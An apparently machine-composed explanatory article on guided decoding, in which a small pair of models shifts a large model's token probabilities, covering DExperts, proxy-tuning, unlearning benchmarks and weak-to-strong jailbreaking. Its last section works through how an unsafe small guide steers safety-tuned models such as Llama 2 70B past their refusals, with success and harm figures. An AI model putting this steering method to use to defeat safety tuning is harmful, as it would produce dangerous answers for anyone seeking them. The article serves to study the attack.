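# Guided decoding as a route for transferring unsafe capabilities into aligned language models

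## Refusing, forgetting and choosing the next word

Guided decoding changes a language model's output as the model generates it. At each step, a signal from outside the model alters the probabilities of the next word, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay the same. The signal can come from a guide pair, which is two smaller models that differ in one training step. The difference between their predictions shifts those of a much larger target model. In weak-to-strong jailbreaking, the pair transfers unsafe behaviour to a target trained to refuse harmful requests. ("Jailbreaking" means getting such a model to answer anyway.) In work on unlearning, researchers have used closely related arithmetic both to hide text that a model should have forgotten and to recover it.

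### How a model picks the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits. They can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one marks a likelier continuation. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

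$$p(\text{token}) = \frac{e^{\,\text{logit}(\text{token})}}{\sum_{v} e^{\,\text{logit}(v)}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens and the text "The capital of France is". If "Paris" has a logit of 5, "a" has 3 and "Lyon" has 1, the probabilities come out at about 87%, 12% and 1.6%.

Decoding is the step that picks a token from that list. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "Lyon" would come up roughly once in sixty tries. Temperature is a number that divides all the logits before they are converted to probabilities. Values near zero give greedy decoding, and values above one make the probabilities more even, so "Lyon" rises to 9% at a temperature of 2. The chosen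 token is then added to the text and the whole computation runs again, so changing one token near the start of an answer can change everything after it.

The model gives every token a probability above zero, because *e* raised to any power is positive, though some decoding rules then discard the least likely tokens. Even when the model refuses a request, the tokens that would begin an answer still have some probability, but it is much lower than that of the tokens that would begin a refusal.

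Researchers often work with the logarithm of the probability. A token's log-probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that step, so adding a number to either has the same effect once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Adding 3 to the score for "Lyon" in the example raises its probability from 1.6% to about 24% without changing the model. Guided decoding adds a number to every token's score at every step, and these numbers come from the guide pair.

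### Pretraining and safety tuning

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and acquires most of its knowledge about the world. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Further training turns it into an assistant, and the part of that training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests is called safety tuning.

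Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, has both base and chat versions. Meta made the chat versions by giving the base versions supervised training on instructions, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to shape the model. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested both versions in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. Given a list of hateful statements to continue, the base model with 70 billion parameters produced toxic text 67.4% of the time, and the chat model produced none. On arithmetic word problems, the base model got 9.6% right and the chat model 51.8%. Liu and colleagues note that the base models struggled to address the question at all, so at least some of the gain in arithmetic probably came from learning to use abilities the model already had, rather than from learning new arithmetic during tuning. A test score depends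 on both a model's abilities and how it responds, and the two are hard to separate by looking only at its answers.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared where models store factual knowledge before and after post-training. They used pairs of simple statements, one true and one false, that differed only in their subject, such as "Paris is in France" and "Seattle is in France". They ran the true statement through a model and saved its internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to its output). Then they ran the false statement repeatedly, replacing a single activation each time with the saved one. If a swap pushed the model's verdict from "false" towards "true", they inferred that the position carried some of the relevant knowledge. They repeated this over many pairs to map these positions in each model. For Llama 3.1 with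 8 billion parameters, the correlation between the base model's map and the fully tuned model's map ranged from about 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements.

Du and colleagues could represent refusal as a direction in the model's activations, but the base model's direction was unlike the tuned model's, and applying the base model's direction to the tuned model had limited effect.

This fits the common view that tuning changes how a model responds far more than the knowledge it stores, but does not prove it. The maps show where a fact enters the computation, and this could be the same in two models that store different numbers of facts. The statements were simple and the main models small by current standards. Activations from the base model nearly always worked when the researchers moved them into the tuned model, but the reverse often failed, which suggests that tuning had developed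 new representations alongside the old ones. The training also covered general helpfulness as well as safety. Still, a safety-tuned model's refusal to explain something is, on its own, poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge to do so.

### Unlearning

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a model, not just have the model decline to share it. One reason is privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the deletion of their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent. Another reason is copyright. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training, and *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, also points to the copyright duties that Article 53 of the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models.

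The reason for unlearning that bears most directly on jailbreaking is hazardous knowledge. A user may persuade a model trained to refuse to reveal dangerous information, but a model that has lost the information should have nothing to reveal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that unlearning should protect even a jailbroken model. Ren and colleagues suggest that filtering harmful knowledge may need only control over outputs, whereas compliance with data protection law may demand real removal. This is hard to reconcile with the protection Li and colleagues hope for, because unlearning loses its main advantage over refusal if the knowledge remains in the model.

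The forget set is the data or facts to be erased. In the strictest sense, unlearning means ending up with the model that training would have produced without the forget set. Exact unlearning does this by retraining on all the other data. Because training involves chance, two runs on identical data give slightly different models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore state that unlearning in this sense must yield the same distribution of models as training from scratch on the remaining data.

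Retraining a large language model this way costs too much to do on request. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two deletion requests that arrive 31 days apart, each with a legal deadline of 30 days, so the developer cannot wait and handle both at once. The best-known way to make retraining cheaper is to split the training data into parts and save copies of the model during training, so that retraining can restart from a copy that was not trained on the forget set. But the developer has to set this up before training begins, so it does not help with a model that already exists, as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes.

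So nearly everyone uses approximate unlearning, which updates a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned the forget set. Formally, some measure of distance between the updated model and the retrained one must stay below a fixed tolerance. One popular measure, borrowed from data privacy, uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any set of possible outcomes, the probability under either model may be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability under the other, plus δ. When both numbers are zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

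The common methods for language models generally don't come with such a guarantee. Gradient ascent, the simplest, runs training in reverse on the forget set, so that the model gives that text a lower probability. A refinement called negative preference optimization treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and limits how fast the model drifts from its starting point. Both methods directly lower the probabilities of certain outputs, but how much they also reduce the underlying knowledge remains an open question.

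Yoon and colleagues think the term "machine unlearning" has become a problem. They would reserve it for methods that researchers judge against a retrained model, and would give other names to training a model to say "I don't know", scrambling its activations on certain topics, and adjusting its logits during generation. Adjusting logits leaves the weights unchanged, so it works as a filter on the model's output. Researchers in the field use the term more loosely, so papers that report successful "unlearning" can describe quite different results.

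### Three benchmarks

The differences affect how researchers measure success. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, tests forgetting with invented authors. The researchers had GPT-4 create 200 of them and write 20 questions and answers about each, then trained existing models on the result. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the rest. Because the facts are made up, they can't have been in any model's pretraining data, and a comparison model trained without the forgotten authors takes little compute to train.

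TOFU's main measure compares the probability a model gives to false answers with the probability it gives to a reworded true one, and tests statistically whether the pattern matches that of the comparison model. It can therefore detect when a model no longer produces the right answer but still rates it above the wrong ones. Maini and colleagues tried four baseline methods, and none unlearned effectively by this standard.

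MUSE tests unlearning methods on real text, using BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. It scores each method on six criteria. Three concern the owner of the data: the model should not recite the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three concern the developer: the model should stay useful, and the method should handle large forget sets and repeated deletion requests. Of eight methods tested on models with 7 billion parameters, most reduced recitation and question-answering to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage about what was in the training data.

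A method can fail the leakage test by suppressing a passage too strongly. If a model assigns the passage a much lower probability than comparable text it was not trained on, the difference reveals that a developer tried to erase it. MUSE checks for this by comparing the model with a retrained one. As Yoon and colleagues point out, its scores for recitation and question-answering are cruder, because they measure overlap with the true text and treat less overlap as better. A model that refuses every question would score very well, even though a properly retrained model would sometimes guess answers that are partly right.

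WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Li and colleagues kept sensitive information out of the public set and chose questions closely related to the dangerous material, reasoning that a model that doesn't know the related facts won't know the most dangerous ones either. They argue that a low score means the model likely lacks the knowledge needed to help cause harm, but that a high score doesn't show it is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

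That second inference is weaker than it looks. WMDP has no comparison model trained without the hazardous material, so nobody knows how such a model would score after otherwise identical training. A model that has learned to do badly on these questions can get the same score as one that never knew the answers.

### Levels of access

What an outsider can do to a model depends on how much of it they can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, a user sends text and gets text back. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, of which the token log-probabilities are the part that matters for decoding. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, and lets the user train the model further.

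Guided decoding needs the middle level of access. In the set-up that Liu and colleagues describe, the person steering must see the target's logits over its entire vocabulary but doesn't need its weights. The guide pair must share that vocabulary so that the models' logits can be matched token by token. Text alone is not enough, because the method works by adding to the target's logits.

Commercial services seldom offer this much. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide to its programming interface, describes an option that returned log-probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens at each position. Such short lists hamper any method that compares distributions, but they don't always prevent it from working. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 with only five values per step, though only for answering questions about recent events. Welleck and colleagues report that providers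 increasingly withhold next-token distributions altogether, partly for security. In contrast, anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, read every probability and retrain it, so guided decoding is one option among several for these models.

When a steered model produces something it would not produce alone, what this shows about the training meant to prevent it depends on where the content came from. Suppose a safety-tuned target refuses a request, but answers it when the difference between the guide pair's predictions is applied at every step. The target may have learned the substance of the answer in pretraining, with safety tuning suppressing it, or the small models may have supplied it. The answer may also be fluent and compliant but have little substance, which a test that counts only refusals would not reveal. The source matters more with an unlearned target,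 because its developer has claimed that the content is gone.

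## How a small pair of models steers a large one

Suppose a developer wants a large base model to answer questions, and has two small models that can serve as a guide pair: a base model and a copy of it that has gone through instruction training. All three models read the same text and compute probabilities for the next token. Subtracting the untuned guide's log-probability from the tuned guide's gives the guide difference for each token. It is positive where training made a token more likely, negative where training made it less likely, and zero where training changed nothing. Steering adds a multiple of this difference to the target's own log-probability:

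$$\log \tilde p(v) = \log p_{\text{target}}(v) + \alpha\,\big[\log p_{\text{tuned}}(v) - \log p_{\text{untuned}}(v)\big] - \log Z$$

Here *v* is a token, α is the steering strength, and *Z* is whatever number makes the new probabilities sum to one. Without the logarithms, the addition becomes a multiplication:

$$\tilde p(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{target}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{untuned}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

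In the earlier example, the target continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at 87%, "a" at 12% and "Lyon" at 1.6%. Suppose the untuned guide gives these tokens 40%, 50% and 10%, and the tuned guide gives them 60%, 15% and 25%. The ratios of tuned to untuned probability are 1.5, 0.3 and 2.5. Training has made the small model much more likely to name a city, but it has raised "Lyon" by a larger factor than "Paris". With α at 1, the steered probabilities are 94.6%, 2.6% and 2.9%. The target now nearly always names a city, and that city is still usually Paris, because the target's original lead for "Paris" outweighs the guides' error. With α at 5, the error has much more effect, and "Lyon" rises to 19%. Once the program has picked a token, it runs all three models on the longer text and repeats the calculation.

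### The first version: DExperts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced this rule in *DExperts* to make text generated by GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. They trained one guide on online comments that human annotators had marked as toxic and the other on non-toxic comments from the same source. Both guides were tuned, whereas later work usually pairs a tuned model with its untuned original.

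The target model generated 25 short continuations of each of 10,000 harmless openings. Without steering, 52% of the openings led to at least one toxic continuation, according to an automatic classifier. Guides the same size as the target cut this to 12.8%, and the smallest guides cut it to 11.8%. Human raters also judged the steered text less toxic overall and equally fluent.

Generating text directly from the non-toxic guide worked much less well, with a figure of 46.4%. An experiment on sentiment suggests why the difference between two models was a better signal than the good model alone. Liu and colleagues trained a positive and a negative guide on about 4,000 film reviews each. Such a guide, used alone, tended to turn every text towards films. Both guides had learned to write about films, so subtracting one from the other should cancel most of that and leave the sentiment.

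Steering made the text less fluent, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a larger model assigns the text lower probability. Perplexity rose from about 25 without steering to 32 with the largest guides and 38 with the smallest. In the sentiment experiment, a larger α made the sentiment stronger but the text less fluent, and a negative α reversed the direction of the sentiment. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the same technique could generate hateful text, and weak-to-strong jailbreaking relies on this ability to steer in either direction.

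DExperts also had a safeguard that some later versions drop. Before adding the guide difference, it removed the target's least likely tokens, so the guides could only reorder continuations that were already plausible. Removing these tokens matters because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large. If the untuned guide gives a token one chance in a million and the tuned guide gives it one in a thousand, the rule multiplies the target's probability by 1,000, even though the token is unlikely under both guides.

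### Why the difference acts as a reward

In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derived the rule from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. They call the method emulated fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ for its answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and penalises it for moving away from the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average, over the tuned model's answers, of the logarithm of the tuned probability divided by the base probability. If π stands for the model in training, the aim is to maximise

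$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define a new distribution by reweighting the base model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ is the sum of the reweighted probabilities over all possible answers. Substituting this definition into the objective turns it into

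$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The maximum therefore comes at π = π\*, so the ideal tuned model is the base model times the exponential of the reward, rescaled.

This equation also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

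$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which answers score higher. That leaves the log-ratio of the tuned model to the base model. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this works for any tuned model, whether or not its developer used reinforcement learning, because there is always a reward for which that model would be the ideal result. This reward describes how training changed the model and need not match anything its developer had in mind.

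A reward can score answers from any model. So take the log-ratio from a small pair and maximise it for a large base model, with the same kind of penalty for moving away from the large model. The solution is

$$\tilde\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{large base}}(y\mid x)\;\frac{\pi_{\text{small tuned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small base}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the steering rule with α at 1, applied to whole answers. Multiplying the log-ratio by the steering strength α has the same effect as dividing the penalty β by α, so α = 2 corresponds to training with half the penalty. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses this to try out different penalties without retraining, by combining an aligned model with the model it was trained from and varying the weight during generation.

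### Whole answers and single tokens

For whole answers, the steered distribution is exactly the optimum for the large model under the small pair's reward. But normalising it requires summing over every possible answer, which no computer can do. Mitchell and colleagues therefore apply the ratio one token at a time and rescale the probabilities at each step, as DExperts does.

The exact rule and the token-by-token rule can give different results, because the token-by-token rule chooses each token without accounting for how the guides differ on later ones. Suppose answers are two tokens long and start with A or B. The target gives A and B 50% each, and the two guides assign the same probabilities to the first token and to whatever follows B. After A there are two possible endings, and the target gives each 50%. Training has raised the guide's probability for one ending from 10% to 50% and lowered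 it for the other from 90% to 50%. The exact rule multiplies the probability of the first ending by 5 and the second by about 0.56, an average factor of about 2.8 for answers starting with A. Answers starting with B are multiplied by 1, so after the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%, the exact rule starts with A about 74% of the time. The token-by-token rule still starts with A 50% of the time, because the guides don't differ on the first token.

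The approximation is exact when the target is the untuned guide and α is 1, because the rule then reproduces the tuned guide. With any other target, the average factor usually varies from one opening to the next. Nobody can compute this factor in full for realistic answers, so experiments have to show whether the approximation makes the results much worse.

### What follows the size of each model

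Mitchell and colleagues wanted to know which abilities come from pretraining and which from tuning. Guided decoding let them vary the model size for each stage separately. They combined a large base model with the tuning difference from a small pair, and a small base model with the difference from a large pair. They did this for three model families (Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon) and compared the combinations with ordinary small and large tuned models. The tests used 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted factual errors and estimated whether a critical user would be satisfied.

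Factual accuracy depended mostly on the size of the base model, and helpfulness on the size of the models that supplied the tuning difference. On a scale where the small tuned model scores zero and the large tuned model scores one, a large base model with small guides reached nearly 0.7 for factuality. For example, suppose the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place, but not reliably the right one. The large base model ranks the right place above other places, but may continue with his year of birth. Adding the difference between the small guides makes places more likely than years, and the large model's own probabilities determine which place it gives.

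The measurements behind this are noisy, so the broad pattern seems more trustworthy than the exact share. GPT-4 and human annotators judged whether each of 100 answers contained a factual error, and they agreed only 61% of the time. The researchers then checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This suggests that GPT-4 was more accurate than the hurried annotators, though it still made many errors.

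Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, used the same contrast to separate instruction-following from pretrained knowledge, without steering a third model. They subtracted a pretrained model's log-probabilities from those of its post-trained version and picked the token with the largest difference. To keep the text sensible, they considered only tokens to which the post-trained model gave a reasonably high probability. If both versions hold much the same knowledge, the subtraction should cancel most of it and leave the behaviour that post-training added.

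The researchers generated answers to about 250,000 instructions this way and trained other models on them, using nine combinations of teacher and student. On WildBench, a test built from real user requests, every student did better than one trained on the teacher's ordinary answers. On MT-Bench, which has only 80 dialogues, the advantage held in only five of the nine combinations. A language model rated the two sets of answers similar in quality, so better writing probably doesn't explain the gains. Better instruction-following is still only indirect evidence that the contrast had filtered out knowledge.

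Ichinose and colleagues also connect the guide difference to what happens in the weights. If post-training changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, then for each token

$$\log p_{\text{tuned}}(v) - \log p_{\text{untuned}}(v) \approx \Delta\theta \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{untuned}}(v)$$

The right-hand side measures how much that change in the weights raises or lowers the token's probability. One can't add the weight change of a 7-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter model, because their weights don't correspond, but one can transfer its effect through the token probabilities, which do.

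### Proxy-tuning on Llama 2

In 2024, DExperts' first author, Alisa Liu, worked with a different team to test how closely a version of the rule, which they called proxy-tuning, matches ordinary tuning on standard tests. They used the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to steer the base versions with 13 and 70 billion, and kept α at 1. Meta had also released chat versions at the larger sizes, so the researchers could compare each steered model with a directly tuned one.

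| Test | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B steered | 13B chat | 70B base | 70B steered | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (AlpacaFarm, % wins) | 82.5 | 2.1 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM, % correct) | 23.0 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 32.4 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations (ToxiGen, %; lower is better) | 0.0 | 70.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
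| Misleading questions, multiple choice (TruthfulQA, % correct) | 55.9 | 38.6 | 57.4 | 61.6 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, free answers (TruthfulQA, % true and informative) | 81.3 | 49.1 | 82.0 | 80.4 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that steering closed on average 91.1% of the gap between the base and chat versions at 13 billion parameters, and 88.1% at 70 billion. (Averaging the rounded scores in the table gives about 92% and 87%.) Results varied widely by task. At 70 billion parameters, steering closed 97% of the gap on open-ended instructions and all of it on toxicity, but only 53% on arithmetic. The steered 70B model solved about as many word problems as the directly tuned 13B model.

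On open-ended answers to misleading questions, the steered model was truthful 92.3% of the time, against 85.8% for the directly tuned one. The researchers suggest that direct tuning may damage some of a model's knowledge, and that steering avoids this by leaving the weights unchanged. Caution may also explain part of the difference. The words that steering promoted most on these questions included "There", most often in "There is no scientific", and "provide", most often in "I cannot provide". Truthfulness kept rising as the researchers increased α, but the answers were most informative at an α of only 0.4.

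In the arithmetic problems, Liu and colleagues compared steering's effect on the left-hand side of each equation, where the model chooses what to calculate, with its effect on the right-hand side, where only one result is correct. For the 13B target, steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left and 0.056 on the right. This agrees with the finding on emulated fine-tuning that the guides contribute more to the approach than to the facts.

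Guides trained on a single task also worked well. On trivia questions, steering raised the 70B base model's score from 45.2% to 62.7%, close to the 63.1% of a directly tuned 70B model. On arithmetic, guides trained on such problems raised its score from 9.6% to 53.9%, though direct training reached 67.9%. The training examples had four hash marks before the final answer, and so did more than 99% of the steered answers. The rule can therefore move a token from near the bottom of the target's ranking to the top, which the filter in DExperts might have prevented.

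The extra computation is modest when the guides are small, because each token needs one pass through the large model and one through each guide. Mitchell and colleagues found that their steered model and the small tuned guide gave similar probabilities for most tokens and differed sharply on only a few. So they had the tuned guide draft several tokens ahead and the other two models check the draft together, which made generation nearly 2.5 times as fast without changing the output.

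### Token probabilities and a shared vocabulary

A partial list of the target's token probabilities can be enough for steering if the relevant tokens are on it. In 2021, Liu and colleagues steered a small version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which showed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

Proxy-tuning GPT-3.5 with five values per step was more limited. The interface did not let users continue a partly written answer, so Liu and colleagues could steer only a single token, the letter of a multiple-choice answer. They gave one guide extra training on news articles relevant to the questions, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Applying the difference between its outputs and those of the guide without that training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though both guides were much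 weaker than GPT-3.5. A guide pair can therefore also transfer information about particular facts when its training supplies them.

Guides and target also normally need a common vocabulary. If one model has a single token for "hypothesis" and another splits it in two, there are no matching entries to combine. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the units in which computers store text. A plain English letter takes one byte, and every model can share the same 256 possible byte values.

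To find the probability of the next byte after "hypot", their method lists the token sequences whose text begins with "hypot" and in which only the last token runs past it. It then groups the sequences by the byte that comes next and adds up the probabilities in each group. In general there would be far too many sequences to list, but most split the text in ways the model's tokenizer never would, and discarding those leaves a small set. The method works for tokenizers based on byte-pair encoding, the most common kind, and its result matches the original model except for any probability the model gives to the discarded sequences.

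Hayase and colleagues used this method to steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with guides from a different family, the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. On arithmetic word problems, the target alone got 55.3% right and the tuned guide alone got 51.9%, while the steered model got 76.6%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the target got 27.8%, the tuned guide 35.2% and the steered model 59.5%. The target scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so much of the gain on MMLU may have come from getting the model to answer in the required form. Generation is slower because the models must now make a prediction for each character, and an English token covers about four and a half characters on average.

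### When the small models change differently

Steering imitates direct tuning only if training would change the large model in much the same way as it changed the small one. In symbols, for every token at a given step,

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{large tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{large base}}(v)} \approx \log\frac{p_{\text{small tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{small base}}(v)} + c$$

where *c* is the same for all tokens and disappears in the rescaling. If the two sides were equal at every step, the steered model would behave exactly like the directly tuned one. The derivation from rewards does not establish this. It shows how to maximise the small pair's reward, and a large model's own training might have produced a different one.

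Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *RAST* on mathematical reasoning, using guides trained by reinforcement learning. They first fed a trained model's solutions to its base model, one token at a time. The base model's top choice matched the next token more than 95% of the time, and the mismatches were mostly where the solution checked a step or changed approach. If training changes so little, and mainly at points like these, the same changes may well suit models of different sizes.

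The results depended heavily on the size of the guides. On a set of competition-style problems with a 32-billion-parameter target, 14-billion-parameter guides recovered 95% of the improvement from direct training. The 7-billion guides recovered 82% and the 1.5-billion guides 40%, though a mismatch in prompts put the smallest pair at a disadvantage. On five of the six tests, the 7-billion pair recovered more of the improvement with a 14-billion target than with the 32-billion one. Ouyang and colleagues infer that a large gap in ability between guides and target can hinder the transfer.

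A large gap in size between the models could make steering less effective in two ways. First, the small model's training may correct mistakes that the large model doesn't make. *Large Decision Models* (2026) tuned models of several sizes to choose between options, and the same training raised accuracy by 15.8 percentage points in a model with 0.8 billion parameters and by 2.3 points in one with 27 billion. These are accuracies from single training runs, not token probabilities, but it would be surprising if such unequal gains came from identical shifts in those probabilities. Second, tuning the large model directly may draw on abilities that the small models lack, in which case the small pair has no such change to pass on. This may be why proxy-tuning did relatively poorly on arithmetic with general-purpose guides.

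Training that adds a lot of new material is harder still to transfer. When Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter guide with extensive further training on code, the steered 70B model solved 70.7% of one set of programming problems, compared with 68.9% for the guide alone and 89.2% for a directly tuned 70B model. In the other three comparisons, the steered model did worse than the guide alone. The researchers suggest that a larger model's general pretraining adds little once the small model has specialised so heavily.

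The kind of training also affects what the small pair transfers. In a case study in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), supervised training on worked examples shifted the ranking of 390 tokens in a response to a reasoning problem and 158 in a response to an unrelated request. Reinforcement learning shifted only a small number of tokens, mostly relevant to the task. Guided decoding transfers all the differences between the two guides, so a pair whose difference comes from supervised training may also transfer unwanted changes.

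Some properties of text may also be hard to control this way. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) propose a rival method that needs no guide models and makes tokens more likely according to word counts in labelled texts. They report that DExperts had 35% accuracy on Llama 3.1 when rewriting text to one of three reading levels, little better than chance, but reached 69% for three levels of politeness. These results call for some caution because they come from the developers of a competing method, but the gap between the two tasks suggests that success in one kind of steering doesn't guarantee success in another.

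Most of these experiments steer a base model towards behaviour that its developers would want. A safety-tuned target has already been trained against the unsafe behaviour that the guide would steer it towards. If the target gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 99% and the first token of an answer 0.1%, the guide difference has to shift the odds between them by a factor of nearly 1,000 before the answer becomes more likely.

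## What the weak-to-strong jailbreaking experiments measured

In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small guide pair can produce a shift that large. They first posted the study in January 2024 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Retraining a 70-billion-parameter model to stop refusing takes a lot of hardware, so they asked whether someone with a small unsafe model could instead use it to steer a large safe model into unsafe answers.

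The weak-to-strong jailbreaking experiments used the same rule as proxy-tuning, but with a safety-tuned target instead of a base model. One guide refuses harmful requests and the other answers them. Suppose the target gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 99% and the first token of an answer 0.1%, while the safe guide gives them 98% and 0.5%, and the unsafe guide gives them 2% and 90%. With α at 1, the guide difference multiplies the answer token's probability by 180 and the refusal token's by about 0.02, which raises the odds of an answer over a refusal by a factor of about 8,800. Counting only these two tokens, the steered model starts to answer about 90% of the time.

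The target is nearly certain to refuse, but this gives little protection because the safe guide is almost as certain to refuse. The rule divides by the safe guide's probabilities, so the two refusals roughly cancel and the steered model follows the unsafe guide. A target would resist better if it refused much more firmly than the smaller safe guide.

The five targets were the chat versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters, Vicuna 13B, Baichuan 2 13B and InternLM 20B. Zhao and colleagues say these models come from three organisations, because they group Vicuna with the Llama models it is based on. The main experiments used guides with 7 billion parameters. For most targets, the researchers compared the target alone, the unsafe guide alone and the steered target. They also compared steering with other attacks and with changing a target's weights.

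Most of the requests came from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 questions covering ten kinds of malicious intent. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Because an answer can avoid those phrases and still be useless, the researchers added two measures of harm. The first was the score from a reward model, trained on people's preferences between answers, with the sign reversed so that higher scores meant more harm. The second was a rating from 1 to 5, which GPT-4 gave to a random 30% of the answers.

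### Success rates and harm scores

These are the results on AdvBench, with the harm scores from the reward model:

| Target | Success, target alone (%) | Success, unsafe guide alone (%) | Success, steered target (%) | Harm, target alone | Harm, unsafe guide alone | Harm, steered target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.3 | 96.5 | 99.4 | 1.12 | 3.36 | 3.85 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.2 | 96.5 | 99.2 | 0.77 | 3.36 | 3.90 |
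| Vicuna 13B | 85.0 | not listed | 100.0 | 2.81 | not listed | 4.31 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 67.7 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 2.47 | 4.69 | 4.82 |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 3.51 | 4.89 | 4.99 |

Steering took Llama 2 70B from answering about one of 520 requests to answering all but about four. The only other large change was in Llama 2 13B, from the same developer and family. The remaining three targets already answered most requests without steering, so their near-perfect steered scores are weak evidence of whether the method can overcome strong safety tuning. Vicuna's high score without steering may partly reflect how the researchers ran it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smaller Vicuna, with 7 billion parameters, answered only 30% of 50 AdvBench requests by a similar phrase test.

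The unsafe guide alone answered 96.5% of the requests. Using it to steer the 70B model raised the success rate by only 2.7 percentage points, or about 14 requests. Someone who only wanted a model that doesn't refuse would have little reason to add the large one. The argument that steering is more dangerous than the guide alone depends on whether the large model's answers are more harmful.

The harm scores suggest that the steered targets' answers were more harmful than the guide's own. On AdvBench, the reward model gave the Llama guide 3.36 and the steered targets 3.85 and 3.90. The gap was wider on MaliciousInstruct, where the guide scored 3.14 and the targets 4.29 and 4.30. Zhao and colleagues also tried samples from two more varied benchmarks. On 330 SALAD-Bench requests, the guide scored 2.29, the 13B target 3.11 and the 70B target 3.32, each with a reported margin of 0.14. On 450 SORRY-Bench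 requests, the scores were 2.37, 2.82 and 2.97, in the same order.

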